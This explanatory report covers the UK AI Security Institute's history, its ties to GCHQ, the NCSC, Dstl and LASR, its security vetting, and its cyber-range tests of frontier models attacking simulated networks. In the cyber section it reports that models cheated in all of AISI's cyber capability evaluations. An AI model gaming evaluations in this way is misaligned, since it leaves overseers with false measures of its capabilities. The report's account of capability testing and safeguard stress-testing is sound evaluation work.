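# How the UK AI Security Institute works with GCHQ, the NCSC, Dstl and the Laboratory for AI Security Research

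## The institute and its four partners

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside the British government that tests the most capable AI models, often before their public release. Its staff try to find out, among other things, how much a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a chemical or biological weapon. For this they need some secret information that other parts of the state hold.

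AISI works with four overlapping partners. Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) is the UK's signals intelligence and cyber agency, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the part of GCHQ that advises the public and industry. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) does science for the Ministry of Defence. The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) is a partnership of government, universities and industry that draws on the other three. Ministers have announced AISI's relations with all four in general terms, but much of what AISI and these partners share is not public.

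### From taskforce to Cabinet Office

AISI began in 2023 as a temporary team. In April, Rishi Sunak's government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million, and in June it appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair. By September the team had become the Frontier AI Taskforce, named after "frontier AI", the usual term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. On 2 November 2023, at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute as its permanent successor, within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 to mark a focus on risks with security implications.

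The institute changed departments in July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister. On 20 July he made Kanishka Narayan the first AI minister with a seat in cabinet, and news came with the appointment that DSIT would be dissolved, according to Akin's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026). MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) summarised a government statement from the next day, which assigned AI policy and AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. The UK government's fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes*, confirmed this and announced an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, with a new AI Taskforce unrelated to the 2023 one. The government assigned AISI to "the Cabinet Office" without specifying whether it would belong to the new office.

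Two documents help show whether the move announced in the fact sheet has happened. On 4 September the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee sent a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), addressed to Narayan at the Cabinet Office and the new business department, where he holds a joint post. On 23 September the Cabinet Office announced a senior appointment at the institute, in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

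AISI's website was slow to reflect the transfer. In mid-October its home page still described the institute as a research organisation within DSIT. The same line appeared at the foot of the page for de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which AISI's two directors published on 30 November, more than four months after the transfer. The outdated line has no legal weight, but anyone who relies on the site alone will misidentify the institute's parent body.

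No Act of Parliament created AISI. At DSIT it was a directorate, an internal division that a prime minister can move by announcement. GCHQ's existence and purposes, by contrast, are written into law.

### Testing by agreement

By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported more than 100 technical staff, £66 million in funding per financial year and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. In October the government promised it a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. AISI studies the misuse of AI in cyber attacks, how well a model's safeguards prevent misuse, whether systems behave as intended, how people can keep control of systems that don't, and how AI might influence people's views. It publishes Inspect, a free software framework for testing models, which safety institutes in several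 other countries use.

AISI is best known for testing AI models before their public release. A developer gives AISI's staff access to a model, and they test what it can do and how easily its safeguards can be bypassed, then suggest fixes. The developer decides what to change and when to release the model. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament from April, Narayan (2026) said AISI had tested over 30 models and described its role as building a body of evidence to inform government decisions.

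All of this depends on the developers' consent. Companies agreed at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to let governments test models before release. Computer Weekly reported in 2024 that the Commons science committee was concerned by press accounts that AISI had been unable to get access to some developers' models. In its reply to the committee, the government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and promised to give the institute a basis in an Act of Parliament. The Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* describes even that promise as aimed at strengthening AISI's voluntary work with developers.

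The legislation had not come by November 2026. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. The committee's MPs added that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) also argued in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI cannot compel a company to share a model and that only legislation could change that.

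In the autumn of 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until US agencies had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which drew on reporting by Politico. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose story ran in Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic did not give AISI Claude Mythos 5.1. But Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told MPs in September that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

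On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. The restriction may well have lasted longer, because AISI was already without Mythos 5.1 before the Politico story appeared. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, but Narayan conceded, in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

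Legal powers of some kind may be coming. Narayan set out the government's latest plans in a speech on 12 October. In IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, complained that they contained no new regulatory power. Later that month the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece hostile to the clause, describes it as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and require them to test their own models, with sanctions for refusal.

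The bill was still not law on 30 November, when the government promised in a statement to pass it and asked AI companies to work with AISI (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). New powers would not necessarily go to the institute. The business committee wants a separate regulator to hold them, with AISI supplying technical evidence to ministers, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

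### The partners

**GCHQ** collects intelligence from communications and electronic equipment, and helps to protect the government's own information. Its legal basis is the Intelligence Services Act 1994. Section 3 places it under the authority of "the Secretary of State", in practice the Foreign Secretary, although GCHQ is not part of the Foreign Office. It may gather intelligence only for national security, for the country's economic well-being as far as the actions or intentions of people abroad affect it, or to prevent or detect serious crime. The Act separately lets it advise on protecting information.

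The Act also limits what GCHQ can tell AISI. Section 4 makes GCHQ's director responsible for ensuring that the agency discloses information only when its own functions or criminal proceedings require it, so wanting to help AISI is not enough by itself. GCHQ's link to AISI began before the institute existed. On 7 September 2023 the government announced that the director, Anne Keast-Butler, would join the advisory board of the Frontier AI Taskforce. The board went on to advise the new institute that November.

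**The NCSC** opened in 2016 as the public-facing part of GCHQ. It publishes guidance, warns organisations of threats and helps them deal with serious attacks. It has no statute of its own and answers to the same minister as GCHQ. The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, for example, designate GCHQ as the national team for responding to cyber incidents, but the NCSC does the work. Any tie between AISI and the NCSC is therefore a tie to GCHQ, though not necessarily to its intelligence side. When Kyle renamed the institute on 14 February 2025, the announcement described the NCSC as a source of expertise for it.

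**Dstl** is an executive agency of the Ministry of Defence, created in 2001. It has its own chief executive and accounts but is legally part of the ministry, so it answers to the Defence Secretary and has no founding Act. It carries out and commissions defence and security research, including work at Porton Down in Wiltshire on protection against chemical and biological weapons. The February 2025 announcement named Dstl as a partner in assessing the risks of frontier AI.

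Unlike the other three partners, **LASR** is an arrangement between organisations. It has no statutory powers. The government launched it in November 2024 to study how AI affects national security. Its members keep their own employers, duties and lines of command, so the member that does a piece of LASR work is responsible for it. The February 2025 announcement also listed LASR among the bodies AISI would work with.

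| Body | Answers to | Legal footing | Main work | Tie to AISI announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | AI minister, Cabinet Office | No statute; part of a department | Testing and research on frontier AI | – |
| GCHQ | Foreign Secretary | Intelligence Services Act 1994 | Signals intelligence, protection of information | September 2023, through the taskforce's board |
| NCSC | Foreign Secretary, through GCHQ | Part of GCHQ | Cyber security advice and incident response | February 2025 |
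| Dstl | Defence Secretary | Executive agency of the Ministry of Defence | Defence and security science | February 2025 |
| LASR | No single minister; members keep their own lines | Partnership without a statute | Research on AI and national security | February 2025 |

These are dates of public announcements. Officials may have worked together earlier, and probably did with the NCSC, since GCHQ's director advised the taskforce from 2023.

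The Home Office, the ministry for policing and domestic security, is another partner. In February 2025 the government announced a criminal misuse team at AISI that would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

### Four kinds of tie

AISI has four kinds of ties to its partners, and the public evidence is stronger for some than for others.

*Shared staff* are people who move from one body to another, either permanently or on secondment, a temporary posting during which they remain employed by their original organisation. The clearest example is Adam Beaumont, who was GCHQ's chief AI officer before he became AISI's interim director. AISI listed him in that post in mid-2026, and de Zoete had taken over as director by September.

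*Shared information* means that knowledge or material passes between bodies while each does its own work. The government promised this kind of tie in February 2025, when it announced that AISI would build on the NCSC's expertise. A promise is weaker evidence than a record of something handed over, and if the material is secret, there may never be a public record.

In *joint work*, two or more bodies produce something together, such as a test, a piece of advice or a plan. On 12 October 2026 Narayan announced one such project, not yet completed, in which AISI, the NCSC and the culture department would develop ways to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* noted that many details of the wider package were still being worked out.

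*Shared governance* gives one body influence over how another is run, as with Keast-Butler's seat on the advisory board. An adviser can press for a line of research or warn against one but cannot order it, and the institute still answers to its own minister.

One person can create several of these ties at once. If an NCSC analyst spends a year at AISI, the two bodies are sharing staff. If she brings a description of how a particular group of hackers works, they are also sharing information, and if they design a test around it, they are doing joint work. The posting involves governance only if she or the NCSC gains a say in what AISI studies next. Evidence of one tie is therefore poor evidence of another. Having a former GCHQ official at the head of AISI does not establish that GCHQ chooses AISI's research, and a jointly signed paper does not establish that any secret information was shared.

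## Security clearances and the movement of staff

The British government sorts its information into three tiers by the harm a leak would cause. Most of it is OFFICIAL, where a leak would normally do moderate damage at worst. A leak of SECRET information could threaten someone's life or seriously damage the country's security or foreign relations. TOP SECRET is for exceptionally sensitive material, which officials assume hostile states will spend heavily to obtain. The Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (2024) defines the tiers and the vetting staff need for regular access to each.

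Vetting is an inquiry into whether the government can trust a person with sensitive material. *National security vetting*, the government's guidance, says that the department responsible for a post chooses the level of vetting. AISI's parent department therefore decides how far to vet AISI's staff, while GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence decide for their own. The partners still control who sees their documents, which matters at least as much as the level of vetting.

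### What each level permits

| Level | What it permits | Main checks | Review due within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) | OFFICIAL information; SECRET only exceptionally, under supervision and with written authorisation | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions | – |
| Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) | Work near people or sites at risk of terrorist attack, or with information useful to terrorists | The above, plus a security questionnaire, spent convictions, and employer and MI5 records | 10 years |
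| Security Check (SC) | Frequent, uncontrolled access to SECRET; occasional, supervised access to TOP SECRET | The above, plus credit and financial history | 10 years |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | Frequent, uncontrolled access to TOP SECRET; any access to TOP SECRET codeword material | The above, plus a full review of finances, a long interview and interviews with referees | 7 years |

The review periods are for ordinary staff, and some contractors have shorter ones. Every civil servant goes through the baseline check, which is a condition of employment rather than a formal clearance. Two rarer levels also exist: an enhanced Security Check, for certain posts that need more assurance than SC, and an enhanced DV, for a very small number of posts. A codeword is an extra label that restricts particular material to a smaller group.

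SC covers people who open SECRET files and anyone else who will know enough to put together a comprehensive picture of a SECRET plan or project. The second group could include an engineer who maintains the computers on which colleagues run sensitive tests, even if she never reads the results.

The baseline check takes weeks or less, but DV can take more than six months, according to the Institute for Government's *Government security vetting*. That is a long wait for candidates when the employer competes with AI companies for staff. An assessor judges each case without a pass mark, weighing the findings against the demands of the post and considering how open the applicant has been. Someone who fails after a provisional job offer cannot take up the post, but can appeal.

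Clearance alone does not entitle anyone to see a particular document. The Cabinet Office policy limits access to people who have both the right clearance and a need to know, meaning their official work requires the information. A chemist at AISI with DV clearance has no right to read an NCSC report on a group of hackers if she does no work on cyber attacks. If a colleague shows it to her, the policy treats the information as compromised, just as if he had shown it to someone with no clearance.

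Under the same policy, officials should share information with people who have a legitimate use for it. An NCSC analyst who believes AISI's testers could use her report therefore has grounds to pass it on, within the legal limits on GCHQ's disclosures. She can also mark it RECIPIENTS ONLY, in which case the named recipients need her permission to show it to anyone else. HMG USE ONLY restricts information to government departments. UK EYES ONLY, which officials can put on SECRET and TOP SECRET material, excludes foreign nationals, whatever their clearance, unless the creator consents.

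### What AISI asks of applicants

According to AISI's *Careers* page in late November 2026, some posts need only baseline vetting. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas. Non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for example through Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain or EU settled status. CTC and SC usually require at least two years of recent UK residence, and DV usually requires at least ten.

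Clearance requirements vary widely between adverts. For its Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team, AISI asked only for the baseline check before appointment but strongly preferred people eligible for CTC (*Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team*). It warned that some posts would need higher clearance. For a post on its strategic awareness work, it required SC and a willingness to undergo DV (*Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*).

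AISI set the strictest conditions for a scientist on its chemical and biological team. Its *Research Scientist* advert, online in October 2025, required applicants to hold DV or be able to get it, and to keep the clearance for as long as they held the job. AISI explained that this largely restricted the post to UK nationals, although it was usually open to applicants of other nationalities. The work included setting thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities and judging what a model should refuse to answer, so the scientist might need to see weapons-related material that AISI could not show to most of its staff.

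These adverts show that AISI sets clearance requirements by post and does not put everyone through the same vetting. They are too few to establish what each team requires as a whole. The cyber advert was a general call for interest, and AISI may well set higher requirements for particular jobs on that team.

The published residence conditions also conflict. AISI's careers page gives the usual requirement for DV as ten years, but another of its research adverts puts it at around five. *National security vetting* contains no minimum number of years for DV. The careers page is the safer guide to AISI's current practice because the copy dates from November 2026. Either figure rules out someone who has just moved to Britain. Under the ten-year requirement, AISI could recruit a researcher from abroad and be unable to give them regular access to TOP SECRET material for a decade.

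Other research bodies have this problem too. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, asked applicants for one security research post to state their nationality at birth, because the post required eligibility for Developed Vetting (DV).

Oddly, the minimum clearance for AISI's most senior official was lower than for its chemical and biological scientist. When AISI advertised for a director in June 2026, it required SC and opened the post to several groups of foreign nationals. Yet the director was to lead AISI's relations with the national security community and handle highly sensitive matters, and SC allows only occasional, supervised access to TOP SECRET material. Because the advert set only a minimum, the person appointed may hold or be seeking DV, but public sources don't show whether this is the case.

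### Who has moved

Ollie Ilott, AISI's founding director, was a career official with no publicly known background in intelligence. He came from the prime minister's private office, where he led the domestic affairs team, and had earlier worked on Brexit and the response to Covid. According to his official biography, *Ollie Ilott*, he next became interim director general for AI at DSIT in August 2025.

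Adam Beaumont of GCHQ replaced him as interim director the following month. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* broke the news in October and reported that Beaumont had joined "last month", so he had been running the institute for some weeks before the public learned of it. AISI confirmed the appointment after Transformer asked about it.

Beaumont had worked in government since 2007. His job as GCHQ's chief AI officer was to understand threats from AI and speed up its responsible use, according to his official biography, *Adam Beaumont*. He had also led an AI research laboratory, managed crises during major terrorist incidents and advised on security policy in London and Washington.

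Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, saw Beaumont's appointment as a step towards security and defence and away from safety. Transformer expected it to lead to closer partnerships with the intelligence agencies. Transformer's prediction is more plausible, because someone with his career would know whom to contact there. But the appointment is weak evidence of a change of direction, because the government had renamed the institute and announced its security focus seven months before Beaumont arrived.

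He stayed for about eleven months. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (21 August 2026) reported that he was leaving and would return to a previous position at GCHQ. It also announced Henry de Zoete as director and Nate Burnikell as chief strategy officer. Both men signed November's letter to the prime minister as AISI's directors.

De Zoete was a special adviser at the Department for Education from 2010 to 2013 and then digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, according to *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026). In 2018 he co-founded Look After My Bills, a service that switched households to cheaper energy suppliers, and he sold it the next year.

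He also helped to create the institute he now runs. As the prime minister's adviser on AI in 2023 and 2024, he led the government's AI strategy, including the founding of AISI and the Bletchley Park summit. He was one of Britain's two lead negotiators for the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. From March to August 2026 he advised DSIT on investment and AI, according to his official biography, *Henry De Zoete*.

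Burnikell, a career civil servant, was already at AISI, although UKTN described both men as joining it. His official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, lists him as head of safety at the taskforce that became AISI, and later as deputy director of AISI's Research Unit, where he set research strategy and led the technical teams. Before that he worked on Covid, supply chains and the scheme that housed Ukrainian refugees in British homes.

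Neither biography lists a post at GCHQ, the NCSC or Dstl. Official biographies can leave things out, but on the public record neither of AISI's two current directors has had an intelligence career. If GCHQ gained influence through Beaumont's post, it lost that channel in August 2026, unless the working habits and contacts he left behind have lasted. In June 2026, AISI's *About* page mentioned other staff, in policy, operations and strategy, with experience in the national security community, but it didn't give their number or their former agencies.

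### How much influence a move gives

No public document gives Beaumont's terms of employment, so it is unclear whether he was on secondment. His interim title, short stay and return to GCHQ all fit a secondment, but he could also have transferred to DSIT and later been rehired by GCHQ.

The difference between a secondment and a permanent move matters because a secondee still has a career at home. If GCHQ lends an official to AISI, she will probably need GCHQ's good opinion for her next promotion, which gives her a reason to avoid decisions at AISI that GCHQ would dislike. She is useful to both organisations because she knows what GCHQ holds and whom to ask for it, and she eventually takes back what she has learned about AI models. Someone who moves permanently brings much the same knowledge at first, but his prospects then depend on AISI. He must still protect the secrets he learned, but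 his knowledge of current operations goes out of date because he no longer has a need to know about them.

In either case, influence depends on the post at AISI. An analyst on loan can suggest a test, while a director can shape policy, staffing and relations with other departments. Even the director's power over research is limited. In the June 2026 advert, AISI described the director and the chief research officer as equal co-leaders, with the director leading on policy, national security and operations, and the chief research officer on scientific direction. Beaumont was still interim director when the advert came out, but it isn't clear whether the same division applied throughout his time at AISI.

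A seat on the advisory board gives a different kind of influence. *Frontier AI Taskforce* (Hogarth, 2023) announced the taskforce's board, which had three members from national security: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ; Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser for intelligence, defence and security; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. They sat alongside Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor. BusinessCloud reported that each member would give evidence-based advice in their own field.

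As GCHQ's director, Keast-Butler could, for example, arrange for a GCHQ expert to join the taskforce for six months, or decline to help with a project she thought unwise. Her advisory role gave her no authority over the taskforce's own staff or budget. An official on loan to the institute has no comparable power over what their home agency provides. This power may have been the most valuable thing about having her on the board, though no published minutes show whether she used it.

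In a 2024 account of its first year, AISI still named Keast-Butler and Collins as board members. By June 2026, it named only Bengio and described the board as made up of national security and machine learning leaders. Whether GCHQ's director still has a seat is not public.

AISI says on its careers page that benefits may differ for people on secondment, which suggests that it takes secondees, but it has not published how many it has or which bodies send them. The institute had about 200 staff in June 2026, so thirty secondees from GCHQ would be a significant share of the workforce, while two would give the agency only a couple of useful contacts. AISI has also not published how many of its staff hold each level of clearance, or how many have gone from AISI to its partners.

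### Three cases

Suppose AISI hires a Brazilian engineer from an AI company in San Francisco, and she moves to London for the job in late 2026. Once she has passed the baseline check, she can use OFFICIAL information, which is probably enough for much of AISI's testing, since AISI fills some posts without further vetting. She can see SECRET material only in exceptional cases, with written authorisation and under supervision. She could normally seek SC from late 2028 but, going by the figure on the careers page, would have to wait until 2036 for DV. Even then, she could not see papers marked UK EYES ONLY unless she had become British or their creator agreed.

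AISI could work around this by dividing the task. A cleared researcher could read an intelligence report about how a group of hackers operates, then ask a colleague without access to the report to build a test of the same general technique using published research. If the request reveals SECRET information, the request is SECRET too, and only the body that created the original information can lower its classification. The colleague also could not check whether the test resembles the real threat. AISI has not published an account of how it divides such work, if it does.

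Suppose AISI's testers find a way to make an unreleased model help with a cyber attack, and the developer's engineer needs the details to fix it. AISI can treat the finding as OFFICIAL and add the SENSITIVE marking, which is for information that would interest an attacker. It can then share the details, because the engineer needs them and OFFICIAL information requires no national security vetting. AISI would have to leave off the HMG USE ONLY marking. It probably handles most of what it tells developers this way.

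Sharing the finding with the engineer becomes much harder if it rests on intelligence. For example, GCHQ may know from a secret source that a hostile state is already using a method the model has reproduced. The engineer would then need a clearance, because the government's *United Kingdom Security Vetting* guidance requires one for anyone in industry whose work for the government involves sensitive material. If she lives in California, she would struggle to meet the usual residence condition. AISI could look for a colleague of hers who already holds a suitable clearance, or ask GCHQ to approve a version of the finding without the secret part.

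That second option might give her a list of outputs to block with no explanation of why they are so dangerous. She could still fix the fault, but she would have less reason to treat it as urgent. AISI can only persuade, so it is in a weak position if the company's staff are not allowed to read its best evidence.

In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed their 2024 agreement on AI security. In a statement published by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, they promised to share information better, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, which share intelligence with one another. The two governments also plan regular exchanges on AI capabilities and testing methods, and will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

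The statement does not specify which channels or who may use them. Five Eyes sharing is mostly between intelligence and security agencies, so a sensitive Canadian report would probably reach AISI through GCHQ or another agency rather than directly from Canada's AI safety institute. That agency could then influence what AISI sees and when. The institutes could still share ordinary research directly.

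The Cabinet Office policy governs how documents are handled, whatever route they take. If Britain and Canada have a security agreement, British officials must protect a Canadian document at least as well as an equivalent British one and strictly enforce the need-to-know principle. Anything sent to Canada must carry a UK prefix so that the Canadian government does not release it under its own disclosure laws.

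Nationality would also affect what staff on exchange could read. Britain and the United States agreed in September 2025 to exchange staff between their institutes, Transformer reported, but neither country has disclosed whether anyone has gone. A Canadian on exchange at AISI with the right clearance and a need to know could read a SECRET report marked FIVE EYES ONLY, but a French colleague with the same clearance and need to know would also need the consent of the report's creator.

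## Cyber tests built with the NCSC

Threat knowledge is what a government knows, partly from secret sources, about who carries out cyber attacks, why and how. It differs from general cyber skill, the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. An engineer at a security company may know many ways to take over a badly run network without knowing which ones a particular gang used in Britain last month, or what the gang wanted. The NCSC is more likely to know, because victims report attacks to it and it is part of GCHQ.

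Some of what the NCSC knows about cyber attacks is public. In the year to August 2026 it received 1,831 reports of attacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began through internet-facing software, phishing, misuse of genuine accounts or remote access services.

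The NCSC also judges it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malware against British power stations, airports and hospitals by 2028, Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* reported in November. AI-assisted attacks had already risen markedly since September, according to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. The attackers relied on cheap open models or illegal resellers of AI access, and exploited weaknesses defenders already knew about.

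AISI's staff can read all of this without a clearance. Secret sources might also reveal which group is active or which firms it will target next, but AISI could see that material only under the vetting and need-to-know rules. Neither AISI nor the NCSC has announced that any test used such material.

### How threat knowledge can inform a test

AISI's early cyber tests included many "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which a model breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that the institute was moving on from these puzzles because they were too simple and unrealistic, and barely represented defenders' monitoring. AISI began to commission and build cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model can attempt a whole attack without touching real systems.

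The designers of a cyber range have to choose what kind of network to simulate. If the NCSC knows, for example, that a foreign state is stealing designs from small engineering firms, AISI can simulate such a firm. Without that knowledge, AISI might simulate whatever network is easiest to build.

They then decide how well to defend it. If the defences are too weak, every good model gets through and the test can't distinguish between them. If the defences are stronger than any that firms use, all the models fail and AISI may miss real progress. The NCSC helps organisations deal with serious attacks, so it can judge which protections a firm of a given size is likely to have.

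Test designers also have to define success, which depends on the attacker's goal. A criminal gang may want to lock a company's files and demand money, while a spy may want to read them for years without being noticed. A test that ends when the model controls the network doesn't distinguish between these goals. The measure of success must also be hard to fake, because AISI found in July 2026 that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

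Judging what a test result means for real networks takes knowledge of the networks firms run and of how attackers behave on them. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and DSIT, tried frontier models in the government's own cyber defence partly because synthetic tests give only a limited understanding of real systems, according to the UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*.

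An official can use secret knowledge at any of these points without sharing it. Suppose an NCSC engineer reviews AISI's plan for a range and recommends another protection for the administrators' computers. Her advice might come from an intelligence report, an incident she worked on or a textbook, and AISI doesn't need to know which. A design review therefore avoids some of the difficulties of sharing documents with uncleared staff, but outsiders can't tell whether intelligence influenced the finished range.

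### The Last Ones

In the spring of 2026, AISI was using a range called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Its designers planted a 32-step route to the goal, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours.

A long chain of steps is a demanding test of reliability. A model with one try at each step and a 90% chance of getting it right would finish all 32 steps in about 3% of runs. At 99% per step, it would finish in about 72%. Real models can go back and try again, so this is only a rough guide, but it helps explain how a modest improvement can take a model from never finishing a range to finishing it often.

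Before April 2026, no publicly released model had completed The Last Ones. That month, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had done so. Around the start of May, it published results showing that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* put the two models at a similar level. AISI saw their skill at cyber attacks as partly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, developers can't easily prevent this skill by leaving hacking out of a model's training.

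AISI acknowledged at the time that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts. Neither model therefore had to avoid detection, and a model that set off many alerts would score as well as one that a security team would have struggled to notice.

The expertise behind these early ranges came largely from SpecterOps, a private American security firm. In a note on *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a page advertising the firm's services, AISI thanks SpecterOps for designing and building the ranges for its research on multi-step attacks. The NCSC may also have advised on them, but the consultation AISI has described publicly concerns the harder ranges it built after April.

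### Zero Energy

AISI published the results from Zero Energy, the hardest of those ranges, on 1 December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the series as built "in consultation with" the NCSC. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI built Zero Energy with SpecterOps and that the NCSC helped to review the range's security architecture.

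The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The company keeps its office, management and research systems in separate parts of the network. Its administrators work from a dedicated computer, its systems sign or encrypt internal traffic, and its machines run automated malware protection. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* calls this network weakly defended, but AISI used that description for The Last Ones.

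The biggest change was that nobody deliberately built a route to the goal into the network. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, describes the network as "threat-modelled, security design reviewed". Threat modelling means working out who might attack a system and how, then checking the design against those attacks. Security engineers routinely do this with public information, so the phrase is not evidence that anyone used secret intelligence.

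Without a planted route, AISI could not be sure that the range was solvable. If every model had failed, the reason could have been that the models were too weak or that the network had no way in. One success showed that there was a way in, which made the other models' failures more informative.

To pass, a model had to produce the stored, scrambled form of an administrator's password on the research network. AISI could check the answer, so a model could not pass just by claiming success. AISI gave the models no hints and no internet access.

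| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gave that run's time, just over five hours, as the model's time, but a typical run took almost three times as long. Its median run was still 64% shorter and 61% cheaper than its predecessor's.

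GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which makes a low success rate very unlikely. But a model with an 80% chance of solving the range would still succeed 12 times in a row about 7% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra might sometimes fail even on this network. Because all the runs took place on one network, they provide little evidence of how the model would do on a different one.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed completely, but it might do better with a larger computing budget. In other research from 2026, AISI found that letting models use more computing power changes how capable they appear and how difficult a task they can solve. Sol still did far worse than the Astra models under AISI's conditions.

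The two Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. This is one reason to take the result more seriously than another completed run of The Last Ones, where a model could succeed by finding and following a path that people had prepared.

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. De Zoete said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer", and TRT Haber reported that staff had planned to use it for several months.

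The range took five months to design, build and secure. At the median price, 12 runs by GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $2,000. Running a model is now the cheap part of such a test, but few people can build a network that the next model won't immediately defeat. If models keep improving at this pace, AISI will need more help building ranges from SpecterOps, the NCSC or its own recruits.

### What the limits do to the result

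AISI tested the models without their cyber safeguards. OpenAI responded that AISI had used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the public version has stricter protections. The results therefore show what the model can do, but not how easily a criminal could get the public version to do it.

The simulated company also had no security team. Its automated protection was running, but no person or AI system watched for intruders or responded to them. In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading too much into the test. Infosecurity Magazine quoted him saying the test was not proof that AI can reliably compromise "any hardened organization today", nor evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

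Some of the technical conditions helped the models. AISI had to turn off a set of Windows protections that worked badly with the simulation, including one for stored credentials. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A wrongly configured router also let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no passwords. AISI had meant them to break in from outside.

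The mistake matters because the four routes that account for 88% of incidents at large organisations, according to the NCSC, are all ways of getting into a network. Zero Energy, as AISI ran it, mainly tested what a model can do once inside. Even without the mistake, it could not have tested phishing, because the fictional company had no real employees to deceive. AISI plans to isolate the next version more strictly and test models from both outside and inside the network.

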